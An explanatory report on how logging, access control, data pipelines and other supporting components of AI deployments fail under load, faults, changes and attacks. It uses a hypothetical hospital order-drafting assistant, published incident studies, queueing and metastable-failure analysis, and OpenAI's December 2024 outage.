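# How logging, access control and data pipelines fail in AI deployments under stress

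## What supports an AI model in use, and what puts it under stress?

An AI model in use is one part of a larger system. Other software identifies who is asking, fetches the data the model works on, checks the output, delivers it to where it takes effect and keeps a record. A supporting component is any part of the deployment, other than the model, that the model needs to run or that people need to govern and check the model. Stress means a condition outside normal operation: a surge in load, a technical fault, a hurried change, an attack, or a shortage of staff or money.

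The running example is a hospital assistant that drafts medication orders for a physician to sign. The assistant is invented, but similar products exist. Oracle (2026) announced a tool that listens to appointments and drafts orders, including prescriptions, for the clinician to review and approve. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* describes a similar tool from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that drafts notes and queues up orders. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) is the best guide to the systems around the model. It describes an assistant inside the Epic system of a Brussels university hospital that answers questions and drafts notes but places no orders. In the assistant's first five months of hospital-wide use, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations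 with it.

### One request through the hospital assistant

Suppose a physician asks the assistant to recommend an antibiotic for a patient with a kidney infection. The identity check comes first, and in Brussels the record system, Epic, performs it. When the physician opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token whose scope depends on the physician's role, the selected patient and the application's own permissions, so the assistant can fetch only what the physician could already view.

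The patient-data feed collects the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions and current medications. Griot and colleagues attach a recording date to each item, so that the model can treat old information as possibly out of date, and add up to 20 clinical documents within a limit of 50,000 characters. The feed must also supply weight and kidney function if the model is drafting orders. A retrieval step then searches a library of guidelines and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. For medical literature, the Brussels model writes a query, a search engine returns documents, and another call to the model picks the best three.

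The model writes a draft with a drug, dose, route and frequency. A content filter screens the draft for material the hospital forbids, such as another patient's details. The dose-limit check, which is rule-based software, compares the dose with a fixed maximum for that drug and patient. If the draft passes, it appears on the physician's screen and becomes an order for the pharmacy once the physician signs it.

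Automatic drug checks are much older than language models. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes an ordering system that calls a checking service for each submitted order and lets the physician cancel the order or override the warning. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes an Epic alert that the prescriber must respond to before continuing, but can dismiss. The limit in the running example is stricter because a draft above the maximum never reaches the physician.

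All these steps are inline, which means that the request waits for each of them. Logging runs out-of-band, alongside the request, which does not wait for it. The assistant sends out telemetry (measurements, logs and traces about its own working) and writes an audit log of who or what took which action and when. This arrangement makes sense because a service that waits for a noncritical component inherits every delay in that component, as Google engineers Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Calculus of Service Availability*. The drawback is that an order can go through even if its record never arrives.

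A function is safety-critical if its failure can let serious harm happen. The parts of the assistant differ a good deal in this respect.

| Part | Position | Can its failure let serious harm happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Inline | Yes. Someone without authority could order drugs, or an order could land in the wrong patient's record. |
| Patient-data feed | Inline | Yes. The model and the dose-limit check both rely on its values. |
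| Guideline retrieval | Inline | Indirectly. An outdated guideline can lead to a bad draft, which later checks may catch. |
| Model | Inline | Yes, which is why checks follow it. |
| Content filter | Inline | Sometimes, depending on what slips through. |
| Dose-limit check | Inline | Yes. It is the last automatic barrier before the physician. |
| Order entry | Inline | Yes. A lost order leaves a patient untreated. |
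| Telemetry and audit log | Out-of-band | Hardly for a single order, but without them an error can repeat for weeks. |

In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, four models planned drug treatment for eight intensive-care cases, and clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16.3% to 57.1% of the regimens, depending on the model. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2, all long superseded, so the rates are no guide to present systems. The dose limit is meant to stop this type of error, but it depends on accurate patient data. If the feed delivers last year's weight, the model drafts the regimen from the wrong weight, and the check uses the same weight to approve it.

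### How the parts fail

Engineers divide a running service into a data plane, which serves requests, and a control plane, which configures, starts, stops and connects the parts of the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In the hospital, the data plane is everything that the antibiotic request passed through. The control plane gives a new physician access, installs a new version of the model, changes the table of maximum doses and starts an extra server.

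AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes because they combine complicated workflows, business logic and databases, while data planes have fewer components. AWS's *Static stability* recommends a data plane that keeps its existing state and continues working when the control plane is down. A hospital assistant built this way would keep drafting orders for physicians who already have access. But the hospital could not disable a stolen account or correct a wrong entry in the dose table during the outage, so the service would look healthier than it was.

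When a check cannot run, a system can fail open, which lets the request through, or fail closed, which refuses it. Treynor and colleagues give the examples of a building's exit door, which opens without a badge in a power cut, and a bank vault, which stays shut if its badge reader cannot reach the access database. If the hospital's dose-limit check is unreachable, failing open shows the physician an unchecked draft, whereas failing closed leaves the physician to prescribe without the assistant. The safer choice depends on the function and on what staff can use instead.

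Failures also differ in how visible they are. A loud failure produces an error or an obvious absence; one Brussels physician reported "No response after 3 minutes". A silent failure produces no error, and the service appears to work. The Brussels assistant also failed silently when its interface did not index pathology results correctly and the model left them out of its summaries. The fault was found because a physician wondered why imaging reports appeared and pathology did not. Such discoveries depend largely on chance. During the pilot, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), and Griot and colleagues found that feedback fell further once use became routine.

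Silent failures can do considerable harm even in hospitals with no AI model. VA OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that a new record system had sent thousands of orders for medical care to an "unknown queue" instead of their destination. The supplier, Oracle Cerner, had not told users that the queue existed. VA OIG reported that clinical reviewers went through 1,286 event assessments and classified 149 adverse events for patients: 2 of major harm, 52 of moderate harm and 95 of minor harm. Safety checks can also fail silently. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions of medication alerts. In some of them the alert did not fire when it should have, and a physician who sees no alert cannot tell whether the order is safe or the check has failed.

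### How dependencies add up

Each inline component is one more thing that has to work. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* distinguishes hard dependencies, without which a system cannot function, from soft ones, whose absence people may tolerate or overlook for a while. If all the dependencies are hard and fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of the parts:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

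The hospital assistant has five supporting components inline before order entry: the identity check, the patient-data feed, guideline retrieval, the content filter and the dose-limit check. If each is available 99.9% of the time, all five are available together about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). Each is down for 8.8 hours a year, and together they stop the service for nearly 44 hours. With the same availability for the model and order entry, the overall figure drops to 99.3%, or about 61 hours of downtime a year.

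The assumption of independence matters little for this chain. Total availability would be exactly 99.5% if the five components never failed at the same time and 99.9% if they always failed together, so the actual figure is between the two. The assumption matters a great deal for backups. Treynor and colleagues calculate that three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory give 99.9999999% availability, but they add that real failures are never wholly uncorrelated, so the actual figure is nowhere near that. A hospital that runs a second dose-limit check on the same servers as the first has gained much less than this calculation would suggest.

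Google's rule of thumb follows from the same calculation. A service typically has 5 to 10 critical dependencies, so each must offer "one additional 9" compared with the service itself. If the hospital targets 99.9% availability and sets aside half the permitted downtime for five dependencies, each must reach 99.99%. Alternatively, the hospital can make a dependency soft, so that the service keeps running without it. If the model can draft without guidelines whenever retrieval is down, availability depends only on the other four components, which together give 99.6%, though some drafts will be less well informed.

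AWS warns that such figures give only a rough order of magnitude, since published availability levels are estimates and components often do better. Still, 99.9% is not a pessimistic assumption for hospital software. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites one hospital system with 99.85% uptime and an emergency department whose records were down for 58 hours, in 12 episodes, between May 2016 and December 2017. A more serious limitation is that uptime figures normally count a component as available whenever it responds, so a data feed that returns the wrong weight all year can score 100%.

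### Five kinds of stress

In a surge, requests arrive faster than the system can serve them. The Brussels server, which cost $400,000, sustains about two requests a second, well above what Griot and colleagues expect from routine use. Suppose a major accident pushes demand on a similar server to three a second. The backlog then grows by one request every second. After six minutes, 360 requests are waiting, and a new one takes three minutes to reach the front. A single question can also take several calls to the model, as the literature search does, and users or programs that give up and try again add to the queue.

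A technical fault, such as a failed disk or a broken network link, removes a component outright. Staff then work around it, usually without the original system's checks. When the critical-care information system of a London teaching hospital went down without warning, staff switched to prescribing on paper. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (*A review of prescribing & administration errors*, 2019) later compared the paper charts with the electronic prescriptions for 47 patients and found 26 medication errors and one omitted allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked charts at the time, but not consistently. In the running example, an order on paper bypasses the dose-limit check.

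Changes also put a system under stress, especially when they reach every machine at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent millions of Windows computers a faulty update that crashed them. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from the outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34.0%). They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing. Patient-data interfaces like those that supply the Brussels assistant's input were down for a median of 5.1 hours at 52 health-care organisations. CrowdStrike's product could stop the computers that answer a physician's request even though it plays no part in answering it.

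A change can also introduce errors while the system keeps running. After a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, adopted a new record system, VA OIG found inaccurate medication lists and order processes that let registered nurses enter orders without authorisation. Both the data feed and the access control had failed while the system was up. VA OIG's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) also includes an allegation that medication lists were imported as free text, which a rule-based dose check would struggle to use.

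In an attack, unlike a fault, someone chooses the targets or at least spreads the damage on purpose. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems of Ireland's national health network in 2021. In such an attack, the hospital assistant would lose the identity check, the data feed and the logs together, along with any backup on the same network. Recovery is slow because the hospital must first establish which machines and accounts it can trust. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that downtime procedures last more than 24 days on average after a successful attack, and that the average cost is $10 million.

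A shortage of staff or money causes harm more slowly and may not produce an incident on any particular day. According to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, changes in clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases or hospital policy can all make an alert malfunction. Someone therefore has to keep the dose table up to date even if the dose-limit software stays the same. If no one is available to do this, the software keeps checking doses against limits that no longer fit the drugs in use. A hospital that can barely afford one model server will also have no backup if that server fails.

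### Three meanings of "degrades first"

The component that "degrades first" can mean the one that fails earliest after a given trigger, the one that fails most often over many incidents, or the one that stays broken longest before anyone notices. In one hospital, these could be three different components in the same year. During a surge, the queue for the model might lengthen before anything else goes wrong. The patient-data feed might account for most of the year's incident reports, and a dose table not revised since the spring might be the fault that goes unnoticed longest.

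Incident reports give some indication of how often failures occur, but they understate silent failures because people can only report problems they notice. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* sorted 427 reports and placed 8 of them (1.9%) under downtime and 96 (22.5%) under interface problems, such as failed data transfer between systems. The hospital district was introducing a new record system at the time, which partly explains the number of interface problems. The US veterans' health service rated frequency and detectability separately when it assessed the unknown queue in December 2021, describing the problem as both "frequently occurring" and "very difficult to detect".

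No published study appears to have measured the order in which the components of an AI deployment fail, so any claim about which fails first has to be based on how the components work and on the timelines of individual outages.

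## Which components fail most often in the incident records?

Incident records show which failures operators noticed, investigated and wrote up, but they cannot establish which component fails first. The most detailed counts come from Microsoft, where engineers log the cause and repair of each incident in an internal database. Two studies use those records.

### Microsoft's incidents up to early 2024

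*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. Its larger dataset holds hundreds of thousands of incidents and allows comparison with Microsoft's other cloud services. A smaller dataset is limited to high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause, which two researchers labelled by hand. The results are percentages or normalised units because company policy keeps the absolute numbers secret.

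In the broad dataset, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other services. Monitors' alarms were false 11.0% of the time for AI services and 3.8% for others. AI incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 time units against 0.65. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak detection partly to immaturity. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The figures are dated, since they describe products that Microsoft was still building in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

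In the narrow dataset, infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, networks and storage, caused 27.2% of serious incidents. Configuration caused 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, and operation errors, such as using expired credentials, 12.7%. Configuration and operation errors together caused 37.2%, a larger share than infrastructure.

The symptoms look quite different from the causes. About half the incidents (49.8%) showed up as a slow or failing service and 35.7% as a failed deployment. The remaining 14.5% were invalid outputs, including the 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned.

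### 156 serious incidents in 2025

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs models for customers. Five engineers sorted the incidents into four categories. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents agreed with the first about 90% of the time.

The largest category is the inference engine, the software that loads the model onto graphics processors and runs each request. The approximate counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages that Ranganathan and colleagues give.

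| Recorded cause | Incidents | Main faults within it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | Timeouts (38), exhausted resources (27), crashes (11) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Misconfigured deployment templates (8), bad machines (6) |
| Model configuration | 25 | Wrong or missing headers, the metadata sent with a request (20); invalid output (5) |
| Operations | 6 | Rollouts (2), misconfigured alerts (1), low traffic that delayed detection (1) |

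Timeouts and exhausted resources in the engine make up about 65 of the 156 incidents, which suggests that load was the most common form of stress.

Monitors caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. In the earlier study, the share was 61.7%, but the difference is weak evidence of improvement because the 2025 count leaves out minor incidents, which monitors may well miss more often.

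### Do supporting components fail first?

The share of incidents that began in supporting components depends on whether the inference engine counts as one. Strictly, it does, because it is software that the model needs to run. Practically all 156 incidents then began in a supporting component, which makes the claim that these components usually fail first true but uninformative. If the engine counts as part of the model, the other three categories account for 62 incidents, or 40%.

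Logging, access control and data pipelines alone account for a much smaller share. Faults in fetching input account for about six incidents, and faults in storage, a data cache and alerting add perhaps four more. Ranganathan and colleagues have no category for access control.

The claim could still be true despite these numbers, because a component can fail early and still fail rarely. The numbers also cover only the part of a request's path that runs through Microsoft's platform, from the gateway that receives the request to the engine's answer. In the running example, the hospital's identity check, patient-data feed and dose table are all outside the platform, so any report of their failure would be in the hospital's files. The counts also aren't adjusted for how often each component is used or changed. The engine works on every request, whereas a hospital may change its dose table once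 a month.

The ranking changes when researchers start from the software around the model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Retrieval was the most common origin, with 38 incidents (25.3%), followed by generation by the model with 31, outside tools with 29, orchestration (the software that sequences the steps) with 28, and mismatches between components with 24.

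Paul and Nandy also estimate that a retrieval failure multiplies later generation errors by 2.3. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to evidence about the order of failures. It supports the claim that the supporting component fails first and the model then writes a fluent answer from the wrong documents.

The evidence is weak, however. The 53 company incidents come from a small number of organisations, and the open-source ones are skewed towards two popular toolkits. Paul and Nandy also excluded cloud outages unless the AI system had made them worse, which removes many of the infrastructure failures that Microsoft's engineers deal with. One of their examples cannot have happened as they describe it. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when passing between Python and TypeScript and then failed an equality test, but both languages store both numbers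 as the same floating-point value.

### What the public can see

Researchers outside the companies depend on what operators publish. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, ICPE, 2025) covers status reports up to August 2024 for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. The median incident took about an hour to resolve. Only 33 of 537 reports (6.15%) included a postmortem, so the public seldom learns the cause in detail.

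The timing of outages gives some indirect evidence about which components fail. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the other two had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one. Chu and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's services were poorly isolated from each other. A fault in a shared component would fit the pattern, but that component could have been the login system, the network or the model servers. Daily data also can't show which service went down first.

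Incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they were more common on weekdays. This could be because use is heavier at those times, because staff install changes during working hours, or because more people are awake to notice problems.

Reports from general cloud providers are more numerous but no more revealing. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 reports from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AWS and Google, which published 2,960 of them, do not disclose detailed root causes. In one AWS report, Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service in Ireland processed log events late for just over four hours. This failure became public because logging was the product and customers were waiting for it. A similar failure in a hospital's audit log might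 not become public, because no customers are waiting for that log.

The newest count, reported in ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, is based on user reports on the website Downdetector. The analytics company Ookla found 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of them. A day counts if user reports exceed ten times the service's own median. Growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

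### Why silent failures seldom enter the record

A fault appears in a study of incidents only if someone or something notices it, it looks serious, and an engineer finds the cause. The silent loss of a log or a safety check can go unnoticed, seem minor, or never be traced to its cause, and so be left out of the study.

Monitors mostly watch for errors and delays. Chen and colleagues show one that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. If a log collector drops records, or the hospital's dose-limit check approves every draft without checking it, no call fails and the physician still receives the draft, perhaps slightly sooner than usual. The 2025 data contain no such case. The six HTTP error codes that Ranganathan and colleagues list, which web services use to report failures, account for all 156 incidents, so a failure in which the service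 kept reporting success could not have entered the set.

Severity ratings can also keep logging failures out of analyses of causes. A weekend without an audit log harms no customer at the time, so the incident, if anyone opens one, will probably get a low rating. Both Microsoft studies excluded low-severity incidents from this part of their work.

Causes are harder to find when evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues required a detailed root cause for their narrow dataset, and Paul and Nandy required a documented one for every incident, so a fault that destroys the logs needed to explain it is less likely to be included. Lost telemetry can also prevent detection, because a monitor that relies on error reports raises no alert when none arrive.

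This can greatly distort a count. Suppose a deployment has 100 loud and 100 silent failures in a year. If staff record all the loud ones but only one in ten of the silent ones, 91% of the 110 recorded incidents will be loud.

Paul and Nandy include more silent failures, because a late complaint from a user was enough for an incident to count. They class 51% of their incidents as silent degradation, which took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one company, a scheduled job changed how the system indexed documents, and the assistant answered from irrelevant ones for nine days until a user complained. At these averages, a service with one crash and one silent failure a month would have an undetected silent failure about 14% of the time and an undetected crash 0.03% of the time. The 4.2-day average covers only the silent failures that somebody eventually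 found.

In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) studied gateways that distribute requests among several model providers. Their own deliberate tests uncovered two other faults, both silent. One lost stored history when operations ran at the same time, and the other corrupted the instructions that a model sends to outside tools. They conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent. However, their catalogue has only five entries and both authors work for a vendor, Metriqual, so it shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

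### How a single cause hides a sequence

Both Microsoft studies assign one cause to each incident. When several categories fit, Chen and colleagues choose the one most prominent in the incident report and the engineers' discussion, while Ranganathan and colleagues choose the one that appears earliest in the incident summary. Ranganathan and colleagues' rule makes the labels consistent, but the first cause mentioned in a summary may not be the first event in the outage.

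Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert that shows how easily the root cause of an incident can get lost. Of the 82 failures it lists, 52 are failed calls to another service, 13 are timeouts, and only six mention the root cause, which was that an application's secret keys had expired. Someone who went by the most frequent message would have blamed the service that did not answer.

The same thing could happen with the hospital assistant. Suppose the patient-data feed slows down, physicians resubmit their requests, and the engine runs out of memory. The monitor flags the engine, the engineer restarts it, and the incident is recorded as an engine failure. Engineers have little reason to investigate further once the service is back. In 75 of the 156 incidents from 2025, they took no action beyond monitoring.

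Official timelines also tend to start too late. Chu and colleagues reconstruct a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, in which user complaints rose at about 17:30. OpenAI began investigating at 17:56, identified the problem at 20:39 and declared it resolved at 20:56. These times show the order of the repair, but not what failed before 17:30 or in what order.

### What a study of failure order would have to record

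Studying the order in which components fail requires knowing when each began to fail, which can be long before anyone detects the failure. For a silent failure, that time is usually known only as a range. Suppose the hospital sends a test order with a deliberately excessive dose through the dose-limit check every morning at 6:00. The check catches the order on Monday and misses it on Tuesday, so it broke during those 24 hours. If the engine timed out at 15:00 on Monday, no one can tell whether the check or the engine failed first. A test every five minutes would normally narrow the range enough to tell.

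The researchers would also need the type of stress and when it began, a map of which components depend on which, and the state of every component throughout the incident, including those that kept working. When several components fail together, the record should list each one and the time it failed, rather than give the incident a single label. The components' clocks must be synchronized, and the measurements must be stored somewhere the outage cannot affect. The data should also include surges and hurried changes that caused no incident, because without them the researchers cannot calculate how often a component fails under a given stress.

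For each incident, Paul and Nandy's coders noted where the failure began, how it spread, how someone detected it and how long detection took, but Paul and Nandy report only totals, not the individual paths. They also built a test system with six components and injected 23 kinds of fault, running each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure. Without a mechanism to cut off a failing component, a fault reached 3.8 components on average.

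In such experiments, the researchers know exactly when the failure starts, but they also choose which component fails first. To find out which would fail first under stress, they would have to apply the stress, for example by tripling the number of requests, without disabling any component themselves. The test system would also need an identity check, an audit log and a content filter. Theirs had none of these, though it did have a query router, a retriever, a reranker, a model, a tool executor and an orchestrator.

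## How does overload in one component spread to the others?

A component under growing load usually slows down before it fails, and the delay rises much faster than the load. The simplest model is a single server that takes requests in the order they arrive. If the server can handle μ requests a second and λ arrive, the mean time from a request's arrival to its answer is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

In a simple queueing model, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second has an average response time, including waiting, of 3.3 milliseconds at 700 arrivals a second, 10 milliseconds at 900 and 100 milliseconds at 990. The last 10% increase in load makes the response time ten times as long because requests arrive unevenly, and a server that is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a cluster of them.

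The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that service times follow an exponential distribution, that the queue has unlimited room, and that no client gives up or retries. It holds only while the arrival rate stays below capacity. Real model servers work on several requests at once, so their exact delays will differ from the formula's, but they also rise steeply near capacity.

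Under these assumptions, a surge causes no lasting harm. Suppose 2,000 requests a second arrive for one minute, which leaves 60,000 waiting. When arrivals return to 700 a second, the backlog shrinks by 300 a second and clears in 200 seconds. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the time such a queue takes to empty is proportional to its length.

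Delay also spreads to the components that are waiting for an answer. Suppose the hospital assistant's front end has 40 workers, each handling one request at a time and waiting for the patient-data feed to reply. The front end can handle 80 requests a second when the feed takes half a second to reply, but only two a second when the feed takes 20 seconds. The remaining requests then queue, including those that need no patient data, and the monitor shows a slow front end.

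### How a retry storm works

Retries can turn a short surge into a lasting overload. Suppose the same server receives 700 new requests a second. If no answer comes within one second, the client sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. The server keeps processing attempts that clients have abandoned. New requests then rise to 2,000 a second for two seconds.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Waiting at the end |
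|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 700 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 700 | 2,700 | 3,400 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 7,200 |
| 6 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 8,300 |

By the fifth second, the clients from the surge have used up their attempts. The server is working at full speed, but the queue is now so long that every answer arrives too late to be of use. The 700 new clients who arrive each second therefore send three attempts each, so the server receives 2,100 attempts a second. That is more than twice its capacity, even though new demand has fallen back to a level at which the server used to answer in 3.3 milliseconds.

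The server can recover only if new requests fall below about 333 a second, because each one may be attempted three times and the server can handle 1,000 attempts a second. At 300 new requests a second, it receives 900 attempts and can reduce the backlog by 100 a second, but at 400 it receives 1,200 and the backlog grows.

These figures assume that every attempt times out and takes the server as much work as the first, that all clients use their three attempts, and that the server never discards abandoned work. If clients waited longer between attempts, or the server dropped expired requests, it could recover at a higher load. Retries at several layers multiply the attempts. If a program makes three attempts and the library it calls makes three for each of those, one request can become nine, and the threshold falls to 111 a second.

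### Metastable failure

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. The trigger, such as a surge or the loss of a server, pushes the load above capacity, and a feedback loop then keeps it there. In the example above, the trigger ends after two seconds and the retries form the loop. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems were already well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

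In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) define a system as safe from metastable failure if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can amplify the overload. For the server above, that limit is 1,000 ÷ 3, or the same 333 requests a second. Between 333 and 1,000, they call the system vulnerable, because it works normally only until a large enough trigger lasts long enough. A server handling 700 requests a second is therefore vulnerable even if its response times are excellent.

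The loop can also reduce capacity instead of adding requests. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of incoming requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which times out. The cache refills only from the database's answers, so it stays empty.

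Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, identified 21 metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. Engineers' errors and latent bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a load spike. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In a Spotify outage in June 2013, the software wrote extra log entries for requests that had timed out. This added to the overload, because logging uses the same machines even when it runs out-of-band.

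Many of the reports lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement, and the 22 cases don't show how common metastable failures are overall. Their count for AWS is more informative, with metastable failures causing at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

Operators could avoid the problem by staying below the safe load, but this is expensive. The Brussels hospital's server sustains about two requests a second. With three attempts per request, its safe load would be two requests every three seconds, so serving two a second safely would take three such servers. Huang and colleagues note that operators run systems in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) adds that this state is sometimes unavoidable.

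### How exact is the threshold?

Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer before retrying, up to three times. When arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, the queue filled up and was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended. Huang and colleagues define the failed state as a permanent overload, but in Alvaro and colleagues' model the queue always drains eventually, though it can take so long that operators have to step in.

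They also found that a server can recover at well above the calculated safe load. With up to four attempts per request, the safe load would be 2.5 requests a second, yet the simulated server recovered quickly when they cut arrivals from 9.5 a second to 8. This was probably because the queue held only 100 requests, or about ten seconds of work, so even the longest wait barely exceeded the timeout. Huang and colleagues' calculation therefore gives a load that is certainly safe, but the actual threshold may be much higher.

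In this model, the single server could get stuck only if arrivals were between about 9 and 10.5 a second. Alvaro and colleagues also modelled two servers in a row, based on an industrial service. The first server received one request every two seconds and passed it to the other, which could process 2.8 a second. Even at this low load, they estimated that the system could take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle back into its long-run behaviour. No single percentage of capacity is safe for every system, because the timeout, the length of the queue and the number of retries at each layer also matter.

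### Is metastable failure always an overload?

In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified class of systems that metastability requires a feedback cycle, in which a quantity depends on its own earlier value. A cycle alone doesn't guarantee metastability, since an ordinary queue has one and still drains.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (June 2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues object to defining metastable failure as overload. They regard overload as a symptom of components disrupting one another as each tries to recover. In a retry storm, the client resends its request to get an answer, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, which delays the answers that would stop the client from resending. Whether the system gets stuck depends on which work the scheduler puts first.

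Operators usually respond to a retry storm with load shedding, which means refusing some requests on purpose. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues prefer to let the server answer new requests before retries, or to make clients wait longer after each failed attempt. In the example with 700 new requests a second, serving those first would take 700 of the server's 1,000 units of capacity. New clients would get answers in milliseconds and have no reason to retry, and the remaining 300 units could go to the backlog. Serving new requests first works only if the server can tell them from retries.

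The main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each server regularly sent the manager a heartbeat, a short message to confirm that it was working. After some servers crashed, the others became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager classed them as failed, put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. This left too few servers active, and those became overloaded too. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed machines had recovered.

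In this case, the overload spread through monitoring. The servers were slow but still working, and the loss of a small piece of telemetry led the control plane to shut them down. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues propose a redesign in which the manager delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. They proved that the redesigned system recovers, but only in a simplified model where servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. They did not test it on the platform itself.

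They also question models like that of Alvaro and colleagues, in which a system's next step depends only on its present state. In their experience, a system's history affects which work it does next. Alvaro and colleagues partly compensate by adjusting their model to match detailed simulations. Both groups' results come mostly from small models, and neither group gives a threshold that a hospital could adopt without testing its own system.

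### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

The best-documented case of overload spreading through an AI company's systems began with a monitoring tool. OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs which program. The models run on each cluster's data plane, and engineers and programs reach its control plane through API servers. According to the company's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), engineers had set up a new telemetry service to collect detailed measurements of the control planes, and it worked as expected on a test cluster on 10 December.

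At 2:23 pm Pacific time the next day, engineers merged the change, which started its automatic deployment. The postmortem's timeline shows it reaching the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20, although the text says it was deployed at 3:12. The service made every machine send requests to the API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster 20 times the size of the test cluster would have had about 400 times the load, which explains why the test went well. OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the service used, but not the load it put on the API servers.

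In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024) of Render, a hosting company that runs its own Kubernetes clusters, explains why telemetry tools are prone to this. These tools usually run one copy per machine, and each copy may request a list of the programs on its machine at startup. Kubernetes doesn't index its database by machine, so it may have to list every program in the cluster and then filter the result.

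Alerts went off at 3:13, and the control planes of most large clusters failed. The data plane could run without them for a while, except for DNS, which programs use to look up each other's network addresses. Each machine cached recent lookups, and these entries expired over the next 20 minutes. Customers noticed minor problems from 3:16, and the impact peaked at 3:40. The caches had masked the damage, which allowed the rollout to continue. Once the caches were empty, the machines sent many more lookups to the DNS servers, which further increased the load on the control plane.

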